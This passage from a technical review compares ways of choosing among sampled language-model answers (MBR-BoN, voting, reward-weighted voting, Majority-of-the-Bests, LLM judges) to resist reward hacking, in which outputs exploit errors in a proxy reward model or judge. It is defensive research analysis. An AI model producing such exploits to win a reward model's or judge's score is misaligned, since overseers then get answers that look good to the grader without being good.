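| PairRM | 20 (0.33) | 0.0001 (0.36) | 20 (0.34) |
| OASST | 20 (0.39) | 20 (0.37) | 15 (0.39) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.1 (0.62) | 5 (0.60) | 0.5 (0.75) |

In both papers, the largest β tested was 20, so the best β for OASST may be higher, and the published results may understate how well MBR-BoN can perform with that proxy. But performance must start to fall at some β above 20, since MBR decoding, which MBR-BoN approaches as β grows, had a win rate of only 36.0% with OASST on AlpacaFarm.

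### A more accurate proxy needs a smaller β

Jinnai and colleagues kept SHP-Large as the proxy on AlpacaFarm and varied the gold reward model, so the proxy's accuracy changed but its scale did not. The best β was close to 0 with SHP-XL as gold (correlation 0.66 with the proxy), and between 0.1 and 1 with OASST (0.29) or PairRM (0.20). They conclude that this correlation seems to be the main influence on the best β.

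The SHP rows of the table fit this pattern. For both proxies, β is largest on harmlessness, where they agreed least with Eurus, and smallest on helpfulness, where they agreed most.

The other rows are less orderly. PairRM's correlation with Eurus was nearly the same on all three datasets, but its tuned β went from 20 to 0.0001 and back. This is probably because β made little difference in these rows, since MBR-BoN's win rates with PairRM and RM-Mistral-7B were all close to 50%. When many values perform almost equally well, which one scores highest is a matter of chance. A tuned β is therefore weak evidence about a proxy's quality unless the choice of β clearly affected the results.

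### How much labeled data tuning needs

Jinnai and colleagues had 1,000 tuning prompts per dataset but later found that ten were enough to beat best-of-N and get close to the best β. Ten prompts need at most 230 gold judgments, even though their pools contain 1,280 answers, because a search over 23 values of β can select at most 23 different answers per prompt.

A developer could also set β without a list of values to try. In any one pool, the selected answer changes at only a few values of β, which can be calculated from the proxy rewards and proximity scores. In the five-answer pool from earlier, the method selects the exploit E when β is below about 2.35 and B when it is above, so judging those two answers covers every possible β. Doing the same for each tuning prompt would also remove the ceiling of 20.

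Ten prompts are too few to find the best β precisely, because the standard error of the win rate is up to 16 percentage points, far more than most of the gains in these experiments. Such a small set probably worked because MBR-BoN beat best-of-N over a wide range of β with these weak proxies, so a rough choice was good enough. With a proxy like RM-Mistral-7B, the same procedure could easily pick a harmful value. A sensible precaution is to include β = 0 in the search and choose another value only if it gives a clear gain.

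### One β for every pool size

Jinnai and colleagues tuned β at N = 128 and used it for every smaller N, but the best value could well change with N. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on predicting when best-of-N will go wrong, describes each answer by its percentile u among the proxy rewards for its prompt. The answer that best-of-N returns has the density

$$p_N(u) = N u^{N-1}$$

Unregularized best-of-N picks the sample with the highest reward-model score, so the probability that its pick is in the top 1% of the reference policy's answers, ranked by that score, is 1 − 0.99^N. This is 8% for N = 8, 47% for N = 64 and 72% for N = 128. A regularization strength β tuned at N = 128 therefore mainly has to correct reward-model errors in this top 1%. At N = 8, best-of-N seldom picks an answer from the top 1%, so a smaller β should suffice if the reward model is more reliable on lower-scoring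 answers.

A second effect partly offsets this one. Only N − 2 of the N similarities in a proximity score can differ between two answers, so a given difference in their average similarity to the other answers shrinks to 75% of its size at N = 8 and 98% at N = 128. The same β therefore regularizes somewhat less in a small pool.

Jinnai and colleagues found similar results at smaller N, so reusing β seems to do little harm there. They didn't test pools larger than 128, where best-of-N selects responses with more extreme scores and the old β may be too weak.

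### Tuning requires the judgments that are missing

MBR-BoN is meant for cases in which the only available reward model is unreliable, but choosing β requires reliable judgments. Both papers used Eurus to choose β and then to grade the results. When Jinnai and colleagues tried other gold models, they tuned β separately for each pair of proxy and gold models, so they again tuned and graded with the same gold model.

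β was tuned on different prompts from those used for testing, but it was still fitted to the gold model's scores, including any errors in them. If Eurus overrates conventional answers, tuning will favor a larger β, and the same error will make the result look like an improvement in testing. Tuning with one gold model and grading with another, or with people, would be a stricter test.

The usual reply is that someone who can't afford to judge every answer may still be able to afford a few judgments. A company might pay experts to assess 230 answers once, but not 128 answers for every prompt its users send. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* makes this argument for its tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, which needs true rewards only for a one-time calibration. Those rewards could come from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for regular use.

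Tuning β in MBR-BoN also takes little compute compared with training, because testing another value only requires adding up stored scores again. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward model, testing each regularization strength takes a training run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, reports having to tune both the usual KL penalty and the new regularizer it proposes in its RLHF experiments. The low compute requirement of MBR-BoN answers the objection about tuning effort, but it doesn't help someone who has no trustworthy judge.

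### Standardizing the rewards for each prompt

Putting all rewards on a common scale is a simple way to fix part of the problem, and it needs no labels. *InfAlign* (2024), a paper on training models for use with methods such as best-of-N, notes that using a weighted sum of several rewards tends to lead to hacking of whichever reward dominates, and recommends calibrating the rewards before combining them.

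One way to do this is to subtract the pool's mean reward, μ_x, and divide by its standard deviation, σ_x. With s(y) as the proximity score, MBR-BoN then maximizes

$$\frac{R(x, y) - \mu_x}{\sigma_x} + \beta\, s(y)$$

Multiplying by σ_x and adding μ_x doesn't change which answer comes first, so the rule is equivalent to maximizing

$$R(x, y) + \beta \sigma_x\, s(y)$$

This is ordinary MBR-BoN with a different strength, βσ_x, for each prompt. The rewards in the five-answer pool have a standard deviation of about 0.42, so B now beats E when β exceeds 2.35 / 0.42 ≈ 5.6. Multiplying the reward model's scores by ten would raise the threshold under the original rule to 23.5 but leave this one at 5.6.

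Standardizing also limits how much one absurdly high score can achieve. Suppose E's proxy reward rises from 2 to 20. Under the original rule, B needs a β above 55 to win. After standardization it needs only 7.3, because E's own score inflates the standard deviation. In a pool of N answers, the top answer can lead the runner-up by at most

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

standard deviations, or 11.4 when N = 128, whereas the lead in raw reward has no limit.

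Standardization has a drawback when all the answers are about equally good. If their proxy rewards differ by only 0.01, the original rule chooses by similarity. Standardizing the rewards scales these differences up to the same spread as on any other prompt, so the reward model's noise affects the choice as much as a real difference in quality would on another prompt.

Replacing rewards with percentiles within the pool is more drastic, because it ignores the size of the exploit's lead. In the five-answer pool, the percentiles are 1.0 for E, 0.8 for D, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for A and 0.2 for C. B then beats E once β exceeds about 1.18, whether E's raw reward is 2 or 20. D, the truly best answer, wins for β between about 1.11 and 1.25, although no β could select it before. But in a pool of 128, the ten highest-scoring answers span only 0.07 in percentile, so even a small β can override the reward model's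 ranking among them. That improves the selection if the top scores are mostly errors, but makes it worse if they are informative.

Rescaling does not make a proxy more accurate, so the best β still depends on how far the proxy can be trusted. Yu and colleagues found evidence of this with caution, their penalty on unfamiliar answers. They scaled the reward and the penalty to unit variance, using a separate set of answers rather than each pool, and combined them with a weight that runs from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). On GSM8K at N = 512, accuracy rose from 76.0% at a weight of 0.4 to a peak of 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, where the reward model was less reliable, the penalty alone did better than the combination.

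### Setting the weight automatically

Jinnai and colleagues suspect that finding β automatically would be hard, since RLHF has no clear strategy for choosing the corresponding setting either. Ichihara and colleagues call choosing β automatically a promising direction for future research. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 automate part of the choice.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) standardizes rewards within each pool and combines them with voting. Each sampled response gets a weight proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is its standardized reward and τ is a temperature. The method sums the weights for each final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. A τ near 0 gives best-of-N, and a very large τ gives majority voting. At τ = 1, a single response that exploits the reward model and scores three standard deviations above the mean counts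 as much as 20 responses with average reward that share an answer. At τ = 3, it counts as much as about three. Standardizing removes the effect of the reward model's scale, but users still have to choose τ, and the method requires final answers that can match exactly.

*RoBoN* (2025), which divides a fixed number of samples among several language models, gives the reward a weight of α and agreement among the answers a weight of 1 − α. This weighted sum is equivalent to setting β = (1 − α)/α, so the right α still depends on the units of the reward, even though α is always between 0 and 1.

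*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) adjusts the reward in methods that steer a model while it writes, using a separate bound on the reward for each prompt. One of its baselines, based on the mean and standard deviation, has no settings of its own to tune. The overall strength is still chosen using validation data. Converted to a regularization strength, the selected values were 2 for one steering method and about 0.67 for the other. The paper suggests that the first method needs stronger regularization because it applies the reward model to unfinished answers, on which the reward model is less accurate.

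One can also tune β against a second reward model instead of human judgments. Jinnai and colleagues' results give some support for this. With SHP-Large as the proxy on AlpacaFarm, tuning against Eurus gave a β of 0.5, and tuning against the less accurate OASST or PairRM gave values between 0.1 and 1. But tuning against SHP-XL, which shares SHP-Large's training procedure, gave a β near 0, which would have switched off the protection against reward hacking. The second model must therefore make different mistakes from the proxy, which is hard to verify without gold judgments.

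## Evidence from LLM judges and from tasks with one right answer

The tests of MBR-BoN all used a small embedding model to measure agreement between answers, and such models often give a right answer and a wrong one nearly the same vector. Researchers have also tried two more precise measures. For open-ended prompts, a language model can judge how good one answer would be if another were right. For problems with a single correct result, a program can check whether two final answers match.

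### A language model as the utility function

Developers often use a language model to grade answers. These LLM judges agree with people more closely when they have a good reference answer to compare against, but a new prompt doesn't come with one. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) got around this with MBR decoding, using each of the other candidates in the pool as the reference in turn. U(y, y') is then the judge's score for y when y' is the reference.

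Wu and colleagues' main judge was Prometheus-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for grading. It reads the prompt, a scoring guide, the candidate and the reference, writes an explanation, and gives a score from 1 to 5. It can also grade without a reference, so they could run best-of-N with it too. They drew 30 answers per prompt from each of five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

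GPT-4o graded the selected answers on two benchmarks. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared each answer with one from GPT-4 to produce a length-corrected win rate. On the 80 two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, it scored answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average change relative to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

| Selection rule | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points) | MT-Bench |
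|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | **+3.62** | **+0.28** |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE (word overlap) | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with an embedding model | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Longest answer | −3.51 | −0.04 |

MBR with Prometheus beat best-of-N with Prometheus for all five models on both benchmarks. Simple word overlap did better than the embedding model, which tended to pick longer answers. This tendency is relevant to the earlier question of whether MBR-BoN's gains come partly from length, although Jinnai and colleagues used a different embedding model.

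Wu and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparison with five more judges. MBR scored higher than best-of-N in all 30 combinations of judge and language model. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the average gain over greedy decoding was 0.41 for MBR and 0.06 for best-of-N. All 30 comparisons use the same 80 conversations, so they are far from independent.

### Where the judge's advantage comes from

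Wu and colleagues suggest that judges may be worse at grading without a reference, or that averaging many scores may smooth out the judge's individual mistakes. They leave distinguishing between these explanations to future work.

The second explanation could account for much of the gain. Suppose each score contains a random error with standard deviation σ. Among 30 equally good candidates, the one that best-of-N selects will have an error of about 2σ in its favor. MBR averages each candidate's scores against the 29 others, which reduces this error to about 0.4σ if the errors are independent. Real errors are not fully independent, since a judge that overrates an answer for its style will probably do so against every reference. A fairer best-of-N baseline would grade each candidate 29 times without a reference and average the results, so that both methods use the same number of judgments.

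The coarse scale also puts best-of-N at a disadvantage. With only five possible scores, many of the 30 candidates tie for first place, whereas MBR averages 29 scores for each candidate, which breaks most of those ties. Wu and colleagues mention this when they compare Prometheus with Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that outputs a continuous score. Best-of-N with Starling gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, slightly more than the 0.28 gained by MBR with Prometheus. Best-of-N with a suitable reward model can therefore match MBR with an LLM judge while using far less computation.

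Universal self-consistency provides a rough estimate of how much agreement contributes by itself. The language model reads all 30 of its own answers in one prompt and picks the most typical, with instructions not to consider quality. With two Llama-3.1 models, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate by an average of 2.35 points over greedy decoding, compared with 4.85 for MBR with Prometheus. So typicality alone gave about half of MBR's gain. The rest may come from the judge's assessment of quality, though the two methods also use different models and present the answers differently.

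### What the judge experiments say about reward hacking

These results are good evidence that agreement can identify better answers, but they provide little evidence about exploits. In the test with Llama-2-70B, performance rose with N for both best-of-N and MBR, then leveled off at about 20 candidates. Best-of-N did not show the usual sign of reward hacking, which is a decline in performance as the pool grows. Wu and colleagues also sampled at a low temperature (0.3), which favors probable words and so makes unusual answers rarer.

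An LLM judge is also less of a safeguard than a pure measure of similarity, because an answer can exploit the judge. Under the instructions for the Llama-3 judges, a good answer should share the reference's content and style, so an exploit that differs from the other candidates should lose points. But if an answer contains something that makes the judge give full marks regardless of the reference, that answer gets full marks against every candidate, and averaging doesn't help. Bertsch and colleagues cite a similar problem in translation, where people preferred different MBR settings from the ones that maximized an automatic quality measure.

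The gold measure here was GPT-4o, another language model, which could share some of the judge's biases. Wu and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed with a human study. AlpacaEval's length correction also rules out the simplest shared bias, a preference for longer answers, and always picking the longest answer did badly.

### The cost of judging every pair

For a pool of 30 candidates, best-of-N needs 30 judgments and MBR needs about 900. The judge has to write an explanation as well as a score for each judgment. The averaging shortcut for embeddings doesn't work with this kind of judge.

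To avoid this extra computation for every user's prompt, Wu and colleagues used MBR to choose training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models on ordinary conversations, generated 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts, and applied DPO with the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. After three rounds, each with new prompts, the 13-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate with greedy decoding rose from 8.2% to 15.3%. Running MBR on the original model gave 13.6%, and three rounds of training on best-of-N's choices gave 12.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 5.2% to 8.9%, below the 10.0% that MBR achieved without the extra training.

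Using MBR at inference time improved writing more than it improved mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the judges struggle with difficult reasoning. On problems with a definite answer, though, measuring agreement doesn't require a judge.

### Voting as MBR decoding

As noted earlier, MBR decoding becomes majority voting if U is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise. Let a(y) be the final answer that a solution y reaches, such as a number or the letter of an option. The proximity score is then

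$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in \text{pool}} \mathbf{1}[a(y') = a(y)] = \frac{n_{a(y)}}{N}$$

where n_a is the number of solutions in the pool that reach answer a. Bertsch and colleagues point out that this makes self-consistency, the name under which majority voting became popular for language models, a special case of MBR.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) prove in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* that if every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the most frequent answer has the lowest expected loss, equal to 1 minus its frequency. The expectation is over the model's own answers, so the result shows that voting is the best way to choose an answer given the model's answer distribution, but not that this distribution is accurate.

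Voting doesn't always help much. Tomov and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from four language models. Voting lowered the error rate by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points compared with a single random answer, and it was practically no better than greedy decoding. This is probably because a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so sampling more answers adds little information. In mathematics, separate solutions can reach the same number by different methods, so their agreement is better evidence.

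They also extend voting to questions with several right answers, such as which oceans border the United States. If each sample is a list, the best list under a natural measure of error includes every item that appears in at least half of the samples. This combined list can differ from every sample, including the medoid (the most central one). With the language model Gemma-3-4B, the combined list had an average of 0.73 wrong or missing items, compared with 0.84 for the medoid. The combined list leaves out an invented item that appears in only a few samples, even if the rest of those samples is correct.

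### Why matching answers tell more than similar essays

Exact match compares only the final answers of two solutions. Mandy's $105 and $106 solutions get a utility of 0, even though their layout and vocabulary are nearly the same. Two correct solutions get a utility of 1 even if their wording is very different.

The effect on MBR-BoN can be large. Suppose that in a pool of 64 solutions, 26 reach the correct answer, one is an exploit, and the other 37 are wrong, with no two of these 38 sharing an answer. With exact match, a correct solution agrees with 25 others and the exploit with none, so their proximity scores differ by 25/64 ≈ 0.39. If the exploit's proxy reward is 0.8 higher than that of the best correct solution, a β just above 2 rejects the exploit.

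Suppose an embedding model gives two solutions a similarity of 0.95 when their answers match and 0.89 when they don't. The difference in proximity scores shrinks to 0.39 × 0.06 ≈ 0.023, and β must exceed 34. Small variations in wording could easily shift the scores by that much, so we might not be able to tell from them which answer has the most support.

Solutions are also unlikely to agree on a specific number by accident. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers tend to be scattered unless the solutions share a particular mistake. Accidental agreement becomes more likely as the number of possible answers falls. On a yes-or-no question, two random samples agree at least half the time even if the model is guessing.

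Exact match also needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* notes that exact match splits the votes when equivalent answers are worded differently, so it uses embeddings of short final answers instead. Voting also fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

### Votes weighted by reward

Majority voting makes no use of a reward model. Reward-weighted voting adds up the proxy rewards of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

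$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{y' :\, a(y') = a} R(x, y')$$

This is still MBR decoding with exact match, except that each solution's vote is weighted by its reward. In MBR-BoN, the only reward that affects a candidate's score is its own, and all solutions' votes have equal weight.

If each ordinary solution in the pool of 64 has a reward of 1, the exploit needs a reward above 26 to win a weighted vote. Voting therefore makes an exploit much harder to select, but an unbounded reward model can still score one high enough to win.

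Adding rewards can also fail without an exploit. If the rewards are negative, every additional vote lowers an answer's total. An answer with ninety solutions and an average reward of −0.5 totals −45, while an answer with two solutions and an average of −1 totals −2 and is selected.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that weighted voting can keep failing however many samples it gets, even when the rewards are perfect. Suppose the correct answer has a reward of 1 and makes up 20% of the samples, while a flawed answer has a reward of 0.5 and makes up 80%. Weighted voting picks the flawed answer because its total reward is twice as large. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest individual reward, so it would usually find the correct one within a few samples.

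Their alternative uses frequency only as a filter. Best-of-Majority discards answers that are rare in the pool and returns the one with the highest reward among the rest. (The full method can submit several answers to the same problem.) The reason this limits reward hacking is simple. Let ε² again be the reward model's average squared error over samples from the reference policy. An answer with probability p contributes p times its own squared error to that average, so

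$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{p}}$$

With ε = 0.05, an answer that makes up 10% of the samples can be overrated by at most 0.16. For an answer that appears once in a thousand samples, the bound is 1.58, which has no effect when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Removing rare answers therefore removes those on which the reward model could be badly wrong. This quantifies the earlier argument that large errors must be rare when the reward model is accurate on average.

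Di and colleagues show that the resulting guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, unlike those for voting and best-of-N, and that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Best-of-Majority outperformed voting and best-of-N on mathematics problems. However, their analysis gives each answer a single reward, while real reward models score whole solutions and can give very different scores to two solutions with the same answer. The filter also removes the correct answer if it is rare.

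Weighted voting doesn't require a reward model. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency (2026)* cuts each solution off partway, has the model regenerate the rest several times, and weights each answer by how often it reappears. If correct answers reappear more reliably than wrong ones, the method can recover a correct answer that is in the minority.

### Voting among the top-ranked solutions

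The combination of reward and voting dates back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K word problems. The researchers trained a verifier to predict whether a solution would reach the correct answer. When the generator and verifier each had 6 billion parameters, accuracy improved as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then declined with more. They attributed the decline to solutions that fool the verifier, an early observation of reward hacking in best-of-N.

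They also let the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer instead of returning only the top one. With 100 solutions, accuracy was highest when only the top 3 to 5 could vote. With 3,200, the best number was about 30, so the best share fell from 3–5% to about 1%. In a larger pool, more legitimate solutions rank just below a single exploit at the top, and voting lets them outvote it.

### Majority-of-the-Bests

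Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, replace the cutoff with a gradual one. They note that best-of-N is random, since a new pool can give a different winner. On about 175 of 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right. If the correct answer is the most likely winner, finding that winner is more reliable than running best-of-N once.

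Running best-of-N many times would be expensive, so Majority-of-the-Bests simulates it with one pool:

1. Sample N solutions and compute their proxy rewards.
2. Draw a subset of m solutions at random from the pool, with replacement, and record the final answer of its highest-scoring member.
3. Repeat step 2 many times (10,000 is usually enough) and return the answer recorded most often.

Steps 2 and 3 need no further calls to either model. They don't even need random draws, because the result has an exact formula. If rank 1 is the lowest reward and rank N the highest, the solution of rank k wins a subset with probability

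$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

The top solution wins whenever the subset contains it, which has probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^m. With N = 64 and m = 8, a single top-scoring exploit wins 11.8% of subsets. The next two solutions win 10.6% and 9.5%, so if they share an answer, that answer wins more subsets than the exploit. In the pool of 64 with 26 correct solutions, the correct answer wins about 36% of subsets if the correct solutions' ranks are spread evenly below the exploit.

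The subsets must be small. With m = N = 64, the top solution would win 63.5% of subsets, more than all the others combined, so the method would always return the best-of-N answer. With m = 1, every solution wins equally often, which gives majority voting. Raising m, like lowering β in MBR-BoN, therefore gives the reward more influence.

The formula makes the method a weighted vote in which the weights depend only on rank, so an exploit that comes first with a reward of 1,000 counts the same as one that barely comes first. Multiplying the reward model's scores by ten doesn't change the result either.

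Several exploits with the same final answer are a greater danger. If six of 64 solutions are such exploits and they rank highest, they win more than half of the subsets of size m = 8, even if the other 58 solutions are correct. Majority voting over all 64 would still choose the correct answer.

Rakhsha and colleagues choose m without labeled data. They compute the distribution of winners for a series of subset sizes, each three-quarters of the previous one, and pick the size at which the distribution changes least from one step to the next. Setting m to the square root of N worked about as well. Not needing labels is a considerable advantage over MBR-BoN, which needs trustworthy judgments to set β.

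The square-root rule also comes close to the best settings that Cobbe and colleagues found by trial. About half of the total weight falls on the top 7 solutions when N = 100 and m = 10, and on the top 39 when N = 3,200 and m = 56.

### How it compares with best-of-N and voting

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks with three language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, for 30 setups in total. Each benchmark had 500 questions, and N was 128. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six setups for each benchmark, with m chosen automatically.

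| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 61.8 | **63.2** |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 62.4 | 59.5 | 61.0 | **66.0** |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 50.9 | 48.7 | 52.8 | **57.0** |
| GSM8K | 84.4 | 83.0 | 81.5 | **85.6** |
| CommonsenseQA | **79.2** | 77.1 | 62.4 | **79.2** |

The paper reports improvements over best-of-N in 25 of the 30 setups, but two of those are exact ties in the published figures, which leaves 23 gains, 2 ties and 5 losses. All the losses were below 1 point. The largest gain was 11.4 points, on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B and the reward model ArmoRM, and the average gain was 3.5 points.

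The gains on the first three benchmarks are too large and consistent to be chance. The published standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because their calculation assumes that four runs on the same question are independent. But even if the correct standard errors were twice as large, the gain of 11.4 points would be more than six standard errors. On CommonsenseQA, the differences between Majority-of-the-Bests and best-of-N are mostly small enough to be chance.

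Majority-of-the-Bests beat majority voting in all 30 setups, so the reward model added useful information throughout. Against weighted voting, it won 27, tied 1 and lost 2. Some of those wins came on CommonsenseQA with the reward model GRM, where weighted voting's accuracy fell to between 36% and 55%. Negative rewards are a likely cause, and they can't cause this failure in a rule that uses only the rewards' ranks.

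The results were closer with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Majority-of-the-Bests still beat best-of-N in 14 of 15 setups, by up to 9.5 points. But weighted voting beat Majority-of-the-Bests in 5 of the 15, with a 3.5-point lead on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Majority-of-the-Bests uses only the rank of each reward, so it loses useful information when the size of the reward is informative.

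Not all of the gains over best-of-N come from avoiding exploits, because voting among best-of-N's likely winners would also help if the reward model's errors were purely random. In one breakdown by question, the method helped most where both models were fairly good but not near-perfect. If the most likely winner is wrong, the method returns that wrong answer almost every time, while best-of-N sometimes picks a right answer by luck.

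Majority-of-the-Bests also doesn't prevent the decline at large N, but it does delay it. In the earlier example based on Yano and colleagues' model, wrong answers overtake correct ones in best-of-N at about 260 samples. Majority-of-the-Bests reaches that point when its subsets have about 260 members, which takes a pool of roughly 68,000 samples if the subset size m is the square root of N.

Rakhsha and colleagues cite MBR-BoN but don't compare against it. Running it on the same stored solutions, once with embeddings and once with exact match as U, would separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the similarity measure.

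## What is lost when typical answers are favored

Choosing by agreement filters out exploits by rejecting unusual answers in general, including some good ones. This has three drawbacks. A rare answer can lose to common ones even when it is better. The winning answer can be a compromise that doesn't properly follow any one approach. And when people ask the same question many times, the answers vary less.

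### Rare answers that are right

In the five-answer example, D was the best answer, but no value of β could select it. We can measure how often something like this happens on problems with a single right answer, because a program can check whether the pool contained it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 solutions to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from three open reasoning models. Majority voting was right 78.4% of the time, but the pool contained the right answer 87.7% of the time, so voting missed an available right answer in about 9% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was in the pool 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), and in the remaining cases no selection rule could have helped.

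Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss when they tested groups of models on 2,450 difficult medical questions in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. The share of questions with at least one correct initial answer was 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the share the groups finally got right. Discussion hardly helped, and when the most common initial answer was wrong and a less common one was right, a committee whose members reviewed each other's answers still gave the common wrong answer 73% of the time. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that debating models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of those splits.

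There seems to be no published count of how often the best open-ended answer lies far from the pool's center, but a translation experiment provides some indirect evidence. In *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024) drew 128 English translations of each German sentence, selected four, and scored them with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with a human translation. Among the four most central translations, the best averaged 39.2 and the worst 31.3. When the four came from different clusters of the pool, the best averaged 44.4 and the worst 21.3. Moving away from the center therefore produced both better and worse translations.

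Favoring typical answers does the most harm on hard problems. Suppose 5% of samples reach the right answer and 10% share one particular mistake. A pool of 64 samples almost always contains the right answer, but the right answer gets more votes than the mistake only about 11% of the time. With 512 samples, that falls to about 0.1%, so drawing more samples makes voting more likely to choose the mistake.

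MBR-BoN can still select the right answer if that answer's proxy reward is high enough. With exact match as U, a right answer with share p of the pool beats a wrong answer with share q only if its reward is higher by more than β(q − p). At β = 5, with shares of 5% and 40%, the reward must be more than 1.75 points higher. On an easy question, where the right answer has 60% of the pool and the mistake 10%, the same β gives the right answer a 2.5-point advantage. A developer who tunes one β on a mixture of prompts may therefore improve results on the easy ones while making results on the hard ones worse.

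The scoring model may also be least reliable on hard questions. Ji and colleagues used 15,336 questions to measure how often a language model acting as judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The judge did worse than the 50% expected by chance on questions where right answers were rarest. Its accuracy was halfway between chance and its highest level when about 15% of samples were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it reached that halfway point at 29% for multiple-choice questions and 37% for open ones.

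The pattern remained when every pool contained exactly two right and six wrong answers, so having fewer right answers to find doesn't fully explain it. Right and wrong solutions to hard questions also seem harder to tell apart. But the pattern almost disappeared with answers from one model that had its extended reasoning switched off.

Combining the judge's rankings with answer frequency still raised accuracy overall, from 63.8% for majority voting to about 70.9% across 81,390 stored pools. Most of the gain came from pools where a wrong answer was more common than the right one.

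New evidence can help where judges fail. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the problem, and replaced the majority answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model rarely changed the majority answer. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) instead trains a model to read the sampled solutions and write a final one, which can differ from the majority answer.

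### Answers that fall between two approaches

Many prompts allow several kinds of answer. If the answers form two separate groups, the center of the pool lies between them.

*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example in which a customer's router keeps losing its connection. The prompt tells the model to give either troubleshooting steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR decoding selected an answer that mixed the two.

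MBR decoding can choose a rare compromise over more common answers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 50 of 100 answers give steps, 45 are emails and 5 mix both. Answers of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, steps and emails have a similarity of 0.3, and mixed answers have a similarity of 0.7 to either. If we ignore the small effect of each answer's similarity to itself, the proximity scores are 0.62 for steps, 0.59 for emails and 0.71 for mixed answers. MBR decoding therefore returns a mixed answer, although only 5% of the answers are mixed and the prompt forbids mixing.

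To measure the problem, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 artificial pools containing 350,000 answers. The answers differed in purpose (to inform, ask, direct or commit to something) in a third of the pools, in emotion (six kinds) in another third, and in format (a sentence, paragraph, list or table) in the rest. The language model OLMo 2 wrote 25 answers of each kind for every prompt.

Cluster optimality is the share of pools in which the MBR choice is also the one MBR would make using only answers of the same kind. It was 36.3% with BERTScore as the utility function and 48.3% with BLEURT, a learned measure of sentence similarity. A random answer would match 4% of the time, so MBR did much better than chance, but more than half of its choices were not the most central answer of their kind. The measure doesn't show whether readers would have preferred the most central answer.

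Eikema and colleagues tried three changes to the utility function:

- A cutoff replaces every similarity below a threshold with a small constant or zero, so that very different answers no longer affect the score.
- Clustering groups the answers by kind and applies MBR decoding only within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings multiply the usual utility by a second similarity, which measures whether two answers are of the same kind.

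With a cutoff of 0.8 in the router example, the scores become 0.45 for steps, about 0.41 for emails and 0.05 for mixed answers, so steps score highest. For the other two methods, Eikema and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedding model from the MBR-BoN experiments, on answers labeled by kind.

The table shows cluster optimality on the artificial pools, then win rates on two benchmarks. The win rates are against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and GPT-4o on MT-Bench, with a utility based on BERTScore and Prometheus as the judge.

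| Utility | Cluster optimality, BERTScore (%) | Cluster optimality, BLEURT (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench, one turn (%) | MT-Bench, several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 | 48 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| Cutoff | 48 | 54 | 96.1 | **90.0** | 70.0 |
| Clustering | 74 | 76 | **97.0** | 80.0 | 72.5 |
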